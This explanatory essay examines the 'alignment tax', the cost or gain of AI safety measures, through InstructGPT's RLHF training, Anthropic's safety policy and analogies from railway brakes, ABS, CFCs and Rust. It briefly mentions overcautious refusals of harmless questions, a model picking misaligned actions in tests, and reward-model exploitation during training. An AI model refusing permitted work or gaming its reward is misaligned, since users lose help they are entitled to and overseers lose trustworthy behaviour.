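# When Safety Features Spread Because They Also Improve Performance

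## What an alignment tax is and how safety can pay for itself

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) voluntarily adopt some safety measures because they also make the product work better or cost less. Other measures reduce performance or require more development effort or time, which gives companies a reason to delay, trim or omit them. Researchers call these drawbacks, measured against an unaligned alternative, the alignment tax. An aligned system, roughly, tries to do what people want and avoids doing harm. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, summarizes this as "helpful, honest, and harmless".

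The alignment tax can be negative, meaning the aligned system performs better or costs less than the unaligned one. A developer who cares only about revenue then has a reason to choose the safer design.

### Base models and the reason to skip a safety measure

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In pretraining, the developer trains a model to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. The resulting base model is awkward to use because it may respond to a question with a list of further questions, as many web pages do. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a much smaller set of examples, or on feedback about its answers, until it behaves as an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained their research models on about 550 billion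 tokens (words or fragments of words) before fine-tuning, and about 4 billion in the main fine-tuning stage.

Much safety training happens during fine-tuning, and it changes the same parameters, or internal numbers, that the model's other skills depend on. Training a model to refuse requests for weapon recipes can therefore make it slightly worse at translation or arithmetic.

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described the commercial problem in a blog post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Suppose several companies have equally capable base models, and one trains its model to be safer but makes it somewhat worse at coding. Customers who care about coding can move to a rival's less aligned model that codes better. Because switching is easy, Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. A company without rivals would still feel some pressure, since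 a weaker model is worth less to its customers and each day of delay loses sales to people who would have paid for the unaligned version. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and won more users, although Leike noted that the products also differed in other ways.

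### From Yudkowsky to Christiano

The idea is older than these products. In *Aligning adds time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, argued that a careful project to build advanced AI would take at least 50% longer than a project cutting every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less. He assumed that both projects had the same ideas and similar computing power, and that the careful one needed only a better than 25% chance of success. He argued largely by analogy. NASA has written almost bug-free code at 100 times the cost per line, and rockets would be far cheaper to design if explosions were acceptable. These comparisons make extra development time plausible for a system that has to work the first time, in conditions that nobody can test beforehand. They are weaker for a chatbot, which a company can monitor and patch after release.

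Wiktionary traces the phrase *alignment tax* to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, crediting the idea to Yudkowsky. In the talk, which circulates as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), Christiano described a possible tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent. He defined the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". His version covered any shortfall, not only the calendar time Yudkowsky had counted. He then discussed reducing the tax by designing algorithms that are easier to align or by converting existing ones without losing performance.

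Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019), noted that Christiano applied the tax to alignment and not to competence, the work of making the system good at its job. The two can be hard to separate. A model that makes fewer factual mistakes is safer, but it is also more competent, which every developer wants anyway.

### Leike's three taxes

Leike divided the alignment tax into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' hours, computing and pay for the people who judge answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release.

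Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already made nearly the same distinctions, asking whether a system can match its rivals on performance, cost and date. He also gave a reason to treat the three separately. In a race where the first system past some threshold wins everything, a project with twice the capability at half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late.

Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human preferences, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3 itself. Most of that cost does not grow with the size of the model, so it is a smaller share of the total for a larger model. The work took about nine months for GPT-3, and reusing the code and data later cut this to about three. He did not expect the savings to last, because people will struggle to judge more capable models' output on hard tasks, and developers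 will then need new methods. The essay *Safety tax functions* treats the tax more generally as something that varies with a technology's capability, so a low tax on today's models is poor evidence about the tax on much stronger ones.

### Turning lost performance into compute

Lost performance is harder to price than months or salaries, because a two-point drop on a benchmark, a standard test, has no obvious value in money. Leike proposed converting the loss into inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it answers. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to match the unaligned model's performance, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra compute is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a scoring method picks the best.

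Take the cost of one answer as the unit. An aligned model that must always write two answers to match its unaligned counterpart costs 2 units where the other costs 1, so the tax is 100%. Now suppose that 90% of tasks need one answer and the remaining 10% need four:

average cost = (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 4) = 1.3 units

If 10% of tasks need four answers, the tax is 30%, because each of those tasks needs three extra answers. The same rule makes best-of-2 a 100% tax, since every task needs one extra answer. Leike's post gives 40% for the four-answer case because he counted all four answers instead of the three extra ones. In general, if a share f of tasks needs n answers, the tax is f × (n − 1).

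The conversion leaves out the work of choosing among the answers. It also assumes that enough attempts will recover the lost performance, which isn't always true. If training has taught a model to decline a certain harmless medical question every time, it will keep declining no matter how much compute is used for more attempts.

The alignment tax a developer can bear depends on what the AI system is used for. Leike considered systems that do alignment research inside a company, where no customer compares prices. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's budget before the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%. A company selling access to the same model could never pass such a markup on to customers.

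### When the tax is negative

Researchers now write the tax as a formula, and the choice of formula determines whether the tax can be negative. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts a model's score on general tests after safety training from its score before, so a model that goes from 70 to 72 has a tax of −2. *SAVeR²* (2026), which covers reasoning models, sets the minimum at zero, so the same improvement would count as no tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as safety fine-tuning that will "inevitably sacrifice model general performance", which assumes a result that experiments should test. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) has the better approach, which is to measure safety and usefulness together without assuming a loss.

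The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Almost any assistant looks useful compared with a base model, which is not trained to be helpful, but it can look worse compared with the same assistant without safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) isolates the effect of safety training by measuring how much usefulness it removes on harmless questions and separating that loss from any weakness the model already had in a given language.

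Part of the disagreement comes from the word "aligned". Askell and colleagues included helpfulness, which customers pay for, in their definition. They also accepted that helping a user will sometimes conflict with avoiding harm to others. Training for everything in their definition can therefore have a negative alignment tax even when the harmlessness part has a positive one.

A single method can also have a negative tax of one kind and a positive tax of another. Leike reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, so its performance tax was negative for everyday use. The training at first lowered scores on some question-answering and translation tests. It also took nine months and a lot of money.

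Askell and colleagues tried a method that took much less work, a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. Two of the researchers wrote it without much care, so the development tax was close to nothing. With the prompt, small models did worse on coding and language tests, while large ones did about as well as before. But even in the large models, the prompt took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens they could read at once. The researchers found that they could train the prompt's effect into the model instead, which frees the space but requires another round of training.

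Tice and colleagues added invented documents about AI systems behaving well to the pretraining data, where they made up about 1% of the text. On test questions that the documents did not cover, their base model chose the misaligned action 6% of the time, against 40% without the documents. Average scores on seven capability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from adding the documents in the last tenth of base-model training, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model. The development tax is small here, but the performance tax may not be. A four-point drop is modest for so large a change in behaviour, yet a company that competes on those tests might still reject the method.

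### Four ways a safety measure can pay

A developer can get its money back from a safety measure through a better product, lower costs, permission to deploy or avoided losses.

The most obvious way a safety feature can pay for itself is by improving the product, so that more customers choose the model. It can also lower costs by allowing the same work to be done with a smaller model, fewer attempts or less human checking. In Leike's terms both are negative taxes, and a developer who had never thought about safety would still benefit from them.

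When a safety measure is a condition of deployment, developers accept it even though it may make the product slower or more expensive, because they cannot launch without it. Anthropic (2026) gave an example when announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for catastrophic risks. The earlier policy made certain safeguards a condition of launching more capable models. To comply, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025 and judged the cost to the company reasonable. Anthropic set that condition for itself, but governments have since taken over part of the role. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks like this one served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE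 Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic describes these laws as requiring developers to create and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is much less demanding than requiring particular safeguards.

Avoided losses are the lawsuits, breaches and lost customers that a safety measure prevents. They are hard to observe because they never happen, and they motivate a developer only to the extent that the developer would bear the loss. A rocket company that skimps on testing risks losing its own rocket, but an AI company may lose very little if its model helps a stranger hurt other people.

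### What would show that performance drove adoption

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reports that process supervision, which gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, has a negative alignment tax in mathematics. It argues that any positive tax may hinder adoption, because developers feel pressure to release the most capable model, so a negative tax could help a method spread. *The case for a negative alignment tax* takes a similarly hopeful view of alignment research in general. But even when a safety method improves performance and spreads widely, the improvement may not be why it spread.

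If companies that show little interest in safety adopt a measure, that suggests performance was the motive. Adoption only by companies with strong safety commitments, or only where a law applies, suggests another motive. If performance was the motive, adoption should also come after someone had shown the gain and before any rule required the measure. Developers' own explanations are some evidence, but they should be discounted because companies like to present commercial decisions as responsible ones. The strongest evidence comes from cases where some or all of the measure hurts performance or costs money. If developers keep the parts that benefit them and drop the rest, performance was probably the reason. If they keep the rest too, they have another reason.

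Anthropic says its classifiers came from a wish to comply, and that some other companies have built similar ones for biological weapons. So a safeguard can spread among competitors without making the product better, at least while companies can bear the burden. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a more burdensome commitment, its pledge to pause development if safety measures fell behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's reasoning that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls this a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The tax account predicts that a company would keep the classifiers and drop the pledge, as Anthropic did.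 But this is one company explaining its own decision, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

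## Safety devices in other industries that also improved performance

AI companies have been making these choices for only a few years, too short to see how most of them turn out, but other industries have longer records. The air brake let railways run heavier trains, and anti-lock brakes let drivers steer during an emergency stop. CFC refrigerants worked well and did not poison people when they leaked into a kitchen. The programming language Rust seems to have reduced the time Google's engineers spend correcting their code.

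### Air brakes on American railways

Before air brakes, brakemen stopped American freight trains by hand. They rode on the roofs of moving cars and turned each car's brake wheel. Some fell off or hit low bridges. George Westinghouse introduced a brake powered by compressed air in 1869. In his first version, the driver sent air down a pipe to the brakes on every car. If the train broke in two, the pipe broke too, and the brakes stopped working.

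His later, automatic brake reversed the arrangement (Usselman, 1984, *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*). Air pressure in the pipe kept the brakes off while the train moved, and each car carried its own reservoir of compressed air. To stop, the driver let air out of the pipe. The fall in pressure opened a valve on each car, and air flowed from the reservoir into a cylinder that applied the brakes. If the train broke in two, air escaped from the pipe and the brakes came on automatically.

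Nearly all American passenger trains had air brakes by 1877. In 1889, the first year with reliable national figures, 23,540 of 25,665 passenger cars (92%) had automatic air brakes, compared with fewer than 8% of freight cars.

This was partly because of who got hurt. Newspapers covered train wrecks in lurid detail, and McDonald (1993) writes in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* that many frightened Americans refused to ride. Freight accidents, by contrast, mostly hurt the railways' own employees, which cost the companies little. Surveys from about 1900 found that employers paid compensation for only about half of workers' deaths, and the average payment was about half a year's wages (Aldrich, *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*).

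Air brakes could make freight trains more productive as well as safer, but a railway could not easily realize the productivity gain on its own. Freight cars travelled over many companies' lines, and the brake needed an unbroken pipe from the locomotive. If a railway equipped its own cars, they would often run in trains with other companies' unequipped ones. There were also about 40 times as many freight cars as passenger cars to equip.

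The brake had a fault on long trains. Pressure fell at the front well before the rear, so the front cars slowed first and the cars behind ran into them. After trials at Burlington, Iowa, in 1886 and 1887, Westinghouse enlarged the pipe and changed the valves so that the signal to brake reached the rear almost at once. American Heritage describes a trial in which a fifty-car freight train going 40 miles an hour stopped within 500 feet with hardly a jolt.

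Several western railways, including the Union Pacific and the Northern Pacific, adopted the freight brake early because they had steep mountain routes, where good brakes were worth more, and common owners who could get them to act together. By 1891, 75–80% of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes, according to notes to a railway history published by Stanford University. The Pennsylvania Railroad bought them for cars carrying livestock, a valuable cargo. This is roughly what we would expect if railways adopted the brake where it was profitable.

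The economic historian Albert Fishlow calculated that air brakes raised productivity much less than steel rails did, and suggested that it was rational for railways to delay adopting them. Usselman thinks this may be right in hindsight. But letters from the 1880s show that railway managers did not know how much the brakes would save them, and disagreed about whether faster freight trains were worth having. If nobody has measured the gain from a safety device, it can spread slowly even when it pays for itself.

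Railways began fitting the improved brake in earnest after 1888. In 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which most of the industry had opposed because of the cost. The Act required locomotives to have power brakes, and each train to have enough cars with working brakes for the driver to control it without brakemen. It also required automatic couplers, so that workers no longer had to stand between cars to join them. Each violation carried a $100 fine. A railway could no longer argue in court that an employee hurt by illegal equipment had accepted the danger by staying in the job.

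Lorenzo Coffin, a campaigner for railway safety, drafted an earlier state law, but American Heritage reports that the railways universally ignored it. The federal law worked, though slowly. A summary from 1893 gives January 1898 as the deadline for brakes and couplers, but regulators extended it to August 1900 after railways asked for more time, many blaming the depression of the mid-1890s. A second Act in 1903 required brakes on half the cars in a train, and regulators raised this to 75% in 1905 and 85% in 1910. By then, only 27,809 of 2,135,121 freight cars (about 1.3%) lacked brakes, according to Webb's *The Economics Of Railroad Construction*.

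The railways had started fitting the brakes five years before the law, so it is hard to say how far they would have gone without it. The law gave every company the same deadline, which removed the problem of one railway equipping its cars for the benefit of others. It also applied to companies that saw too little profit in the brakes to buy them voluntarily.

Fewer brakemen died. Aldrich's figures show deaths from falls and overhead obstructions dropping from 3.25 per thousand trainmen a year around 1890 to 2.03 in 1901. Deaths from all causes, however, rose from 6.45 per thousand in 1895 to 7.35 in 1901. Subtracting the deaths from braking and coupling leaves the other causes:

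1895: 6.45 − 2.44 − 1.20 = 2.81 per thousand

1901: 7.35 − 2.03 − 0.78 = 4.54 per thousand

Deaths from other causes therefore rose by about 60% while the new equipment was spreading. The brakes may have contributed by allowing railways to run trains in more dangerous ways. Webb wrote that very heavy freight trains would be "absolutely unsafe" without them at almost any speed. But 1895 was a depression year, and busier railways tend to have more accidents whatever brakes they use. The national totals can't separate these explanations.

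### Anti-lock brakes and the Munich taxis

Risk compensation occurs when people use a safety gain to go faster or take on more, and so lose some or all of the gain. Formal models of AI development now include it. Anti-lock brakes (ABS) let psychologists look for it on the road.

Hard braking can lock a car's wheels, and if the front wheels lock, the car skids straight ahead no matter how the driver turns the steering wheel. According to Work Truck, an antilock braking system (ABS) senses when a wheel is about to lock and releases and reapplies its brake many times a second. The driver can then steer while braking, and on many surfaces the car also stops sooner. Mercedes-Benz and the parts maker Bosch introduced the modern electronic version in 1978.

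The best-known experiment used taxis in Munich in the 1980s, some with ABS and some with ordinary brakes. Aschenbrenner and Biehl, who describe the research in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, were testing risk homeostasis theory, the psychologist Gerald Wilde's proposal that people accept a certain level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it. ABS does not change how much risk a driver will accept, so the theory predicts it will not reduce accidents in the long run. ABS suited the test because it had done well on test tracks and few cars had it yet.

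The drivers with ABS had slightly more accidents than those without it over the same mileage in similar conditions, although the difference could have been chance. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes a taxi had, recorded sharper cornering and more conflicts with other traffic in the ABS taxis. These observations matter more than the accident count because they show that drivers behaved differently with ABS.

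Another study of taxis, *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, found that those with ABS followed the vehicle in front more closely. It found no difference in speed, perhaps because heavy traffic kept drivers from going as fast as they liked. Drivers of taxis with ABS also wore seat belts less often, but differences between the drivers or cars might explain that. Taxi drivers spend all day in their cars and learn what the brakes can do, so they may compensate for better brakes more than other drivers do.

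Crash statistics for ordinary drivers give Wilde's theory less support. Early US government studies found more deaths in cars with ABS. Kahane and Dang (2009) studied the question again with more data for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*. According to Consumer Reports' *Government study confirms ABS effectiveness, but mysteries linger* (2009), they used 11 years of records and found almost no overall effect on fatal crashes. Nonfatal crashes fell by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks. If drivers had offset the whole benefit by taking more risks, nonfatal crashes would not have fallen.

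The result for fatal crashes combines two opposite changes. Automotive Fleet reports that cars with ABS hit fewer pedestrians and, on wet roads, fewer other vehicles, but ran off the road more often. This increase could be risk compensation, if drivers went faster because they trusted the brakes. But ABS also lets drivers steer during a panicked stop, so they could steer off the road without having taken any extra risk.

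Some drivers may also use ABS badly, since it works only while they keep pressing the brake pedal firmly. A British study by the transport research organisation TRL found more accidents among older men and among women driving cars with ABS, including those who knew how it worked. TRL suggested that younger men might find it physically easier to brake hard enough, which would make the disappointing record of ABS partly a design problem.

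Stopping sooner can also endanger the driver behind. In crash data from five US states, cars with ABS were about 32% less likely to hit the car in front on wet roads and about 30% more likely to be hit from the rear. Both estimates are uncertain, the second by about 14 percentage points either way.

On balance, the evidence supports partial compensation. Some drivers with ABS follow more closely or corner harder, but nonfatal crashes still fall. From September 2011, US law required every new passenger vehicle to have electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids. All the available systems included ABS, so we can learn little about whether buyers wanted ABS from its adoption in the last new cars to get it.

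### CFC refrigerants

A refrigerator cools by letting a liquid, called the refrigerant, evaporate in pipes inside the cabinet, where it absorbs heat. A compressor then squeezes the vapour, which turns back into a liquid outside the cabinet and releases the heat. In the 1920s the usual refrigerants were ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride. All three are toxic, some can burn, and leaks killed people in their homes.

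In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, turned to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants. These compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine evaporate at temperatures suitable for refrigeration, do not burn and are barely toxic. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated their low toxicity and non-flammability to the American Chemical Society by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it.

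CFCs made refrigerators easier to sell because a leak would no longer poison the household, and they also worked well as refrigerants. Manufacturers adopted them without any government having to require it. CFCs became standard in home refrigerators during the 1930s, and later in air conditioners. After the Second World War, manufacturers also used them in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids.

The risk they had been chosen to reduce did fall. But CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, and for the same reason they last for decades in the air. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland showed where this could lead. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃), which protects life on the ground from ultraviolet light:

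Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, so it can start again. One atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

Midgley could not have discovered the damage to the ozone layer by testing his refrigerant more carefully in the laboratory, because the damage happens only in the upper atmosphere. Customers had no reason to complain, because their refrigerators worked and each household's share of the damage was too small to notice.

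Countries acted fastest where replacing CFCs was cheap. The United States and a few others banned them from most spray cans in the late 1970s, since other propellants were available. Refrigerators and air conditioners had no equally convenient substitute, so manufacturers kept using CFCs in them. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later strengthened it to require a phase-out by 1996 in richer countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

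The treaty worked, but CFCs last so long that scientists don't expect ozone over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 level until the 2060s. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced some CFCs, contain no chlorine and don't deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty in 2016 to reduce them too.

### Rust in Android

Much of the software that runs phones is written in the programming languages C and C++. A mistake in either can let a program write outside its own block of memory, or use a block after releasing it. Attackers exploit these memory-safety flaws to take control of a device. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them. Its compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, rejects code that breaks strict rules about memory, and Rust programs perform further checks as they run.

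Google began moving new Android code to Rust and other memory-safe languages around 2019. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019, 76% of its total (The Hacker News, 2025). Google (2024) projected 36 for all of 2024, or 24% of the total. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time. Rust was responsible for only part of the decline, because Google also moved some work to other safe languages and added protections to its older code.

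Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, also compared how Rust and C++ affect engineers' work. He used changes of similar size by Google's Android developers, many of whom write both languages. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. These are Google's own figures, and developers may have chosen Rust for jobs that were easier to get right, such as building a new component instead of altering an old one. Still, the difference in rollbacks is large, and Rust kept its advantage as its use grew.

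Google did not know about this advantage when it adopted Rust. Vander Stoep writes that the company chose Rust for security, and he calls the effect on delivery "the biggest surprise". Google had earlier cited the growing cost and complexity of dealing with memory-safety flaws, so it may have adopted Rust to avoid those costs but is unlikely to have done so to speed up development. Faster development may help explain why Google has continued. By 2025, its developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to Android, after subtracting deleted code.

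Vander Stoep estimates that Rust code has over 1,000 times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line than Android's C and C++ code, but the Rust figure is based on a single flaw, which Google caught before release. One flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust is 0.2 per million, against roughly 1,000 per million for the older languages. Four more flaws would reduce the ratio from about 5,000 to about 1,000. The improvement is clearly enormous, but one flaw is too few to measure it precisely.

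Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, and Google does not plan to rewrite all of it. Its reason is that vulnerabilities become rarer as code ages and people find and fix them. Google models this as exponential decay. If a vulnerability lasts L years on average, the share left after t years is e^(−t/L). With Google's figure of 2.5 years for L, the share left in five-year-old code is:

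e^(−5/2.5) = e^(−2) ≈ 0.14

Five-year-old code would then have about 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, or 3.4 times fewer based on lifetimes from a study of other software. Either way, an hour spent writing new code safely prevents more flaws than an hour spent rewriting old code. Focusing on new code is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it leaves some old flaws in place, any one of which may be enough for an attacker.

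Google's security researchers have broken into Pixel phone modems over the internet. In April 2026, the company described adding its first Rust code to a Pixel modem, to read replies from the system that looks up internet addresses. *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* warns that the rest of the modem's software, which is mostly memory-unsafe, may contain other critical flaws. The Rust component took up 371 kilobytes, which might be too much for smaller devices. It also made the modem slower and less power-efficient until engineers fixed a problem in how they had combined the old and new code. Rust's effect on performance therefore depends on where developers use it and whether they measure code size, speed or power use.

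The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA found that over half of critical open-source projects still use memory-unsafe languages, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

Vander Stoep suggests that as the code gets safer, Android might recover some of the performance and productivity it gave up for security. That could be reasonable, because some older protections slow phones down and may become less necessary. But they still matter for now. One of them, a memory allocator that surrounds large blocks with guard areas, made the flaw that Google caught in its Rust code unexploitable.

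### Who gains and who bears the risk

Adoption was fastest where a buyer or manufacturer could benefit without others adopting the device too. Frigidaire could switch refrigerants without waiting for its competitors, and a railway could equip its own passenger trains. On freight trains, the benefit depended on what other railways did, and completing adoption required a law.

Private benefit can also be a poor measure of a device's value to everyone else. Matthes (2013) found in German accident data that ABS and stability control reduce the damage when another driver causes an accident. Car buyers have little reason to pay for this benefit, so he argues that an unregulated market would probably sell too few of these systems. CFCs, by contrast, seemed more valuable than they were because neither manufacturers nor customers paid for the damage to the ozone layer.

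Governments can correct this without requiring a particular device. Before 1908, a worker's death cost an American railway perhaps $200. That year Congress made it much harder for railways to escape liability, and the cost rose to about $2,000. Aldrich credits this law and the workers' compensation laws that followed with making large companies suddenly interested in safety. The death rate among railway employees fell steadily after 1910.

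## How training on human preferences made models safer and more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people prefer. An AI company could benefit from RLHF without waiting for others to adopt it, unlike a railway fitting brakes to its freight cars, and its customers could notice the difference in their first conversation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this difference by comparing how two models continue an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base model Llama 3.1 405B gives the right name, then continues with text about internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has had RLHF and other fine-tuning, names George W. Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

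Christiano and colleagues developed RLHF in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, and others later used it to improve summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied it to the whole range of tasks that OpenAI's customers brought to GPT-3, which produced InstructGPT.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who did well on a test of spotting harmful text. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. The contractors wrote good answers to some of these prompts and to others they made up themselves. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate their answers to about 13,000 prompts.

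Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt, which produced between six and 36 pairs to compare. Askell and colleagues had already found that models learned much more from ranked comparisons than from imitating good examples when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries. Comparisons added little when an answer could only be right or wrong.

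OpenAI used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a person will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average of −log P over all the pairs, which makes the contractors' choices as probable as possible. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would often disagree with any one of them.

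In the last step, the model answered about 31,000 prompts for which nobody had written or ranked answers. The reward model scored its answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization made high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm tried to maximize this objective:

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and z is a passage from GPT-3's original training data. The model in training gives answer y with probability π(y|x), and the starting model, which had learned from demonstrations, gives it with probability π₀(y|x).

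The score r(x, y) pushes the model towards answers that people should like. But the reward model is only a rough guide to what people like, and with nothing to restrain it the training could find odd answers that score well and that no contractor would have chosen. The part containing β is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. OpenAI's default value for β was 0.02. Suppose an answer is 100 tokens long and the new model gives each token twice the probability that the starting model did:

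penalty = 0.02 × 100 × log 2 ≈ 1.4 points

The drift is worthwhile only if the new answer scores at least 1.4 points higher than the one it replaces. At a 1.4-point lead, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the new answer about 80% of the time.

The γ term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text, as it did in pretraining. OpenAI added it after finding that RLHF had damaged some of GPT-3's other skills. Setting γ to zero removes this protection, and OpenAI set it to 27.8 for the models it called InstructGPT.

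### What OpenAI gained and lost

Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when OpenAI gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. A model less than a hundredth of the size is much cheaper to run, so RLHF gave OpenAI a better product and a way to cut costs.

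GPT-3 was easy to beat because it was a base model. A 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on demonstrations was a harder test. Evaluators preferred InstructGPT's outputs to that model's about 73% of the time, which suggests that the rankings and reinforcement learning were worth the extra effort. People who had supplied none of the training data liked InstructGPT's outputs about as much as the contractors who had supplied it did.

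Some of the improvements also made InstructGPT safer than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarizing a document, where the answer should only contain information from the source, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

The results for toxic language are less reassuring. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was no better without that instruction. When researchers asked for biased and offensive text, its average toxicity score was 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. InstructGPT had mainly become better at following instructions, which improves safety only when the instructions are safe. It did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

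RLHF also made the model worse at some standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues gave the 175-billion-parameter models a few worked examples of each task and recorded these scores:

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF without pretraining data | RLHF with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
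| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in pretraining data recovered most of the losses, and the HellaSwag score ended up higher than GPT-3's. In experiments on the smallest model, even raising the drift penalty to 100 times its default did not restore the lost benchmark performance, and it lowered the answers' reward model scores.

Adding pretraining data restored less of the lost performance when the models had no worked examples to follow. RLHF lowered the DROP score from 27.5 to 13.1, and pretraining data raised it only to 15.2. Adding the data may also have reversed some of RLHF's gain in truthfulness. In one version of TruthfulQA, 25% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 75% after RLHF alone and 69% after RLHF with pretraining data.

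These losses probably mattered less to customers than the table suggests. Question answering and classification, which automatic tests can score easily, made up only about 18% of what customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. OpenAI still wanted to reverse the losses. Its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), gives the familiar reason that an alignment tax discourages adoption.

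Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took little computing compared with pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of work at a million billion operations a second. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took 60, about 1.6% as much, and the training on demonstrations took another 4.9. Leike's guess that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3 also includes researchers, contractors and failed attempts, so most of the development tax probably came from people's time. OpenAI said that so little training could do so much because it "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out with prompts.

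### Small models lost ability and large ones gained

Askell and colleagues found that the loss in performance could disappear in larger models. Their assistant prompt hurt small models, but it raised the scores of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters on two programming tests. Models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The prompt also had a greater effect on toxic language in larger models, which wrote more toxic text than smaller models without the prompt but less with it.

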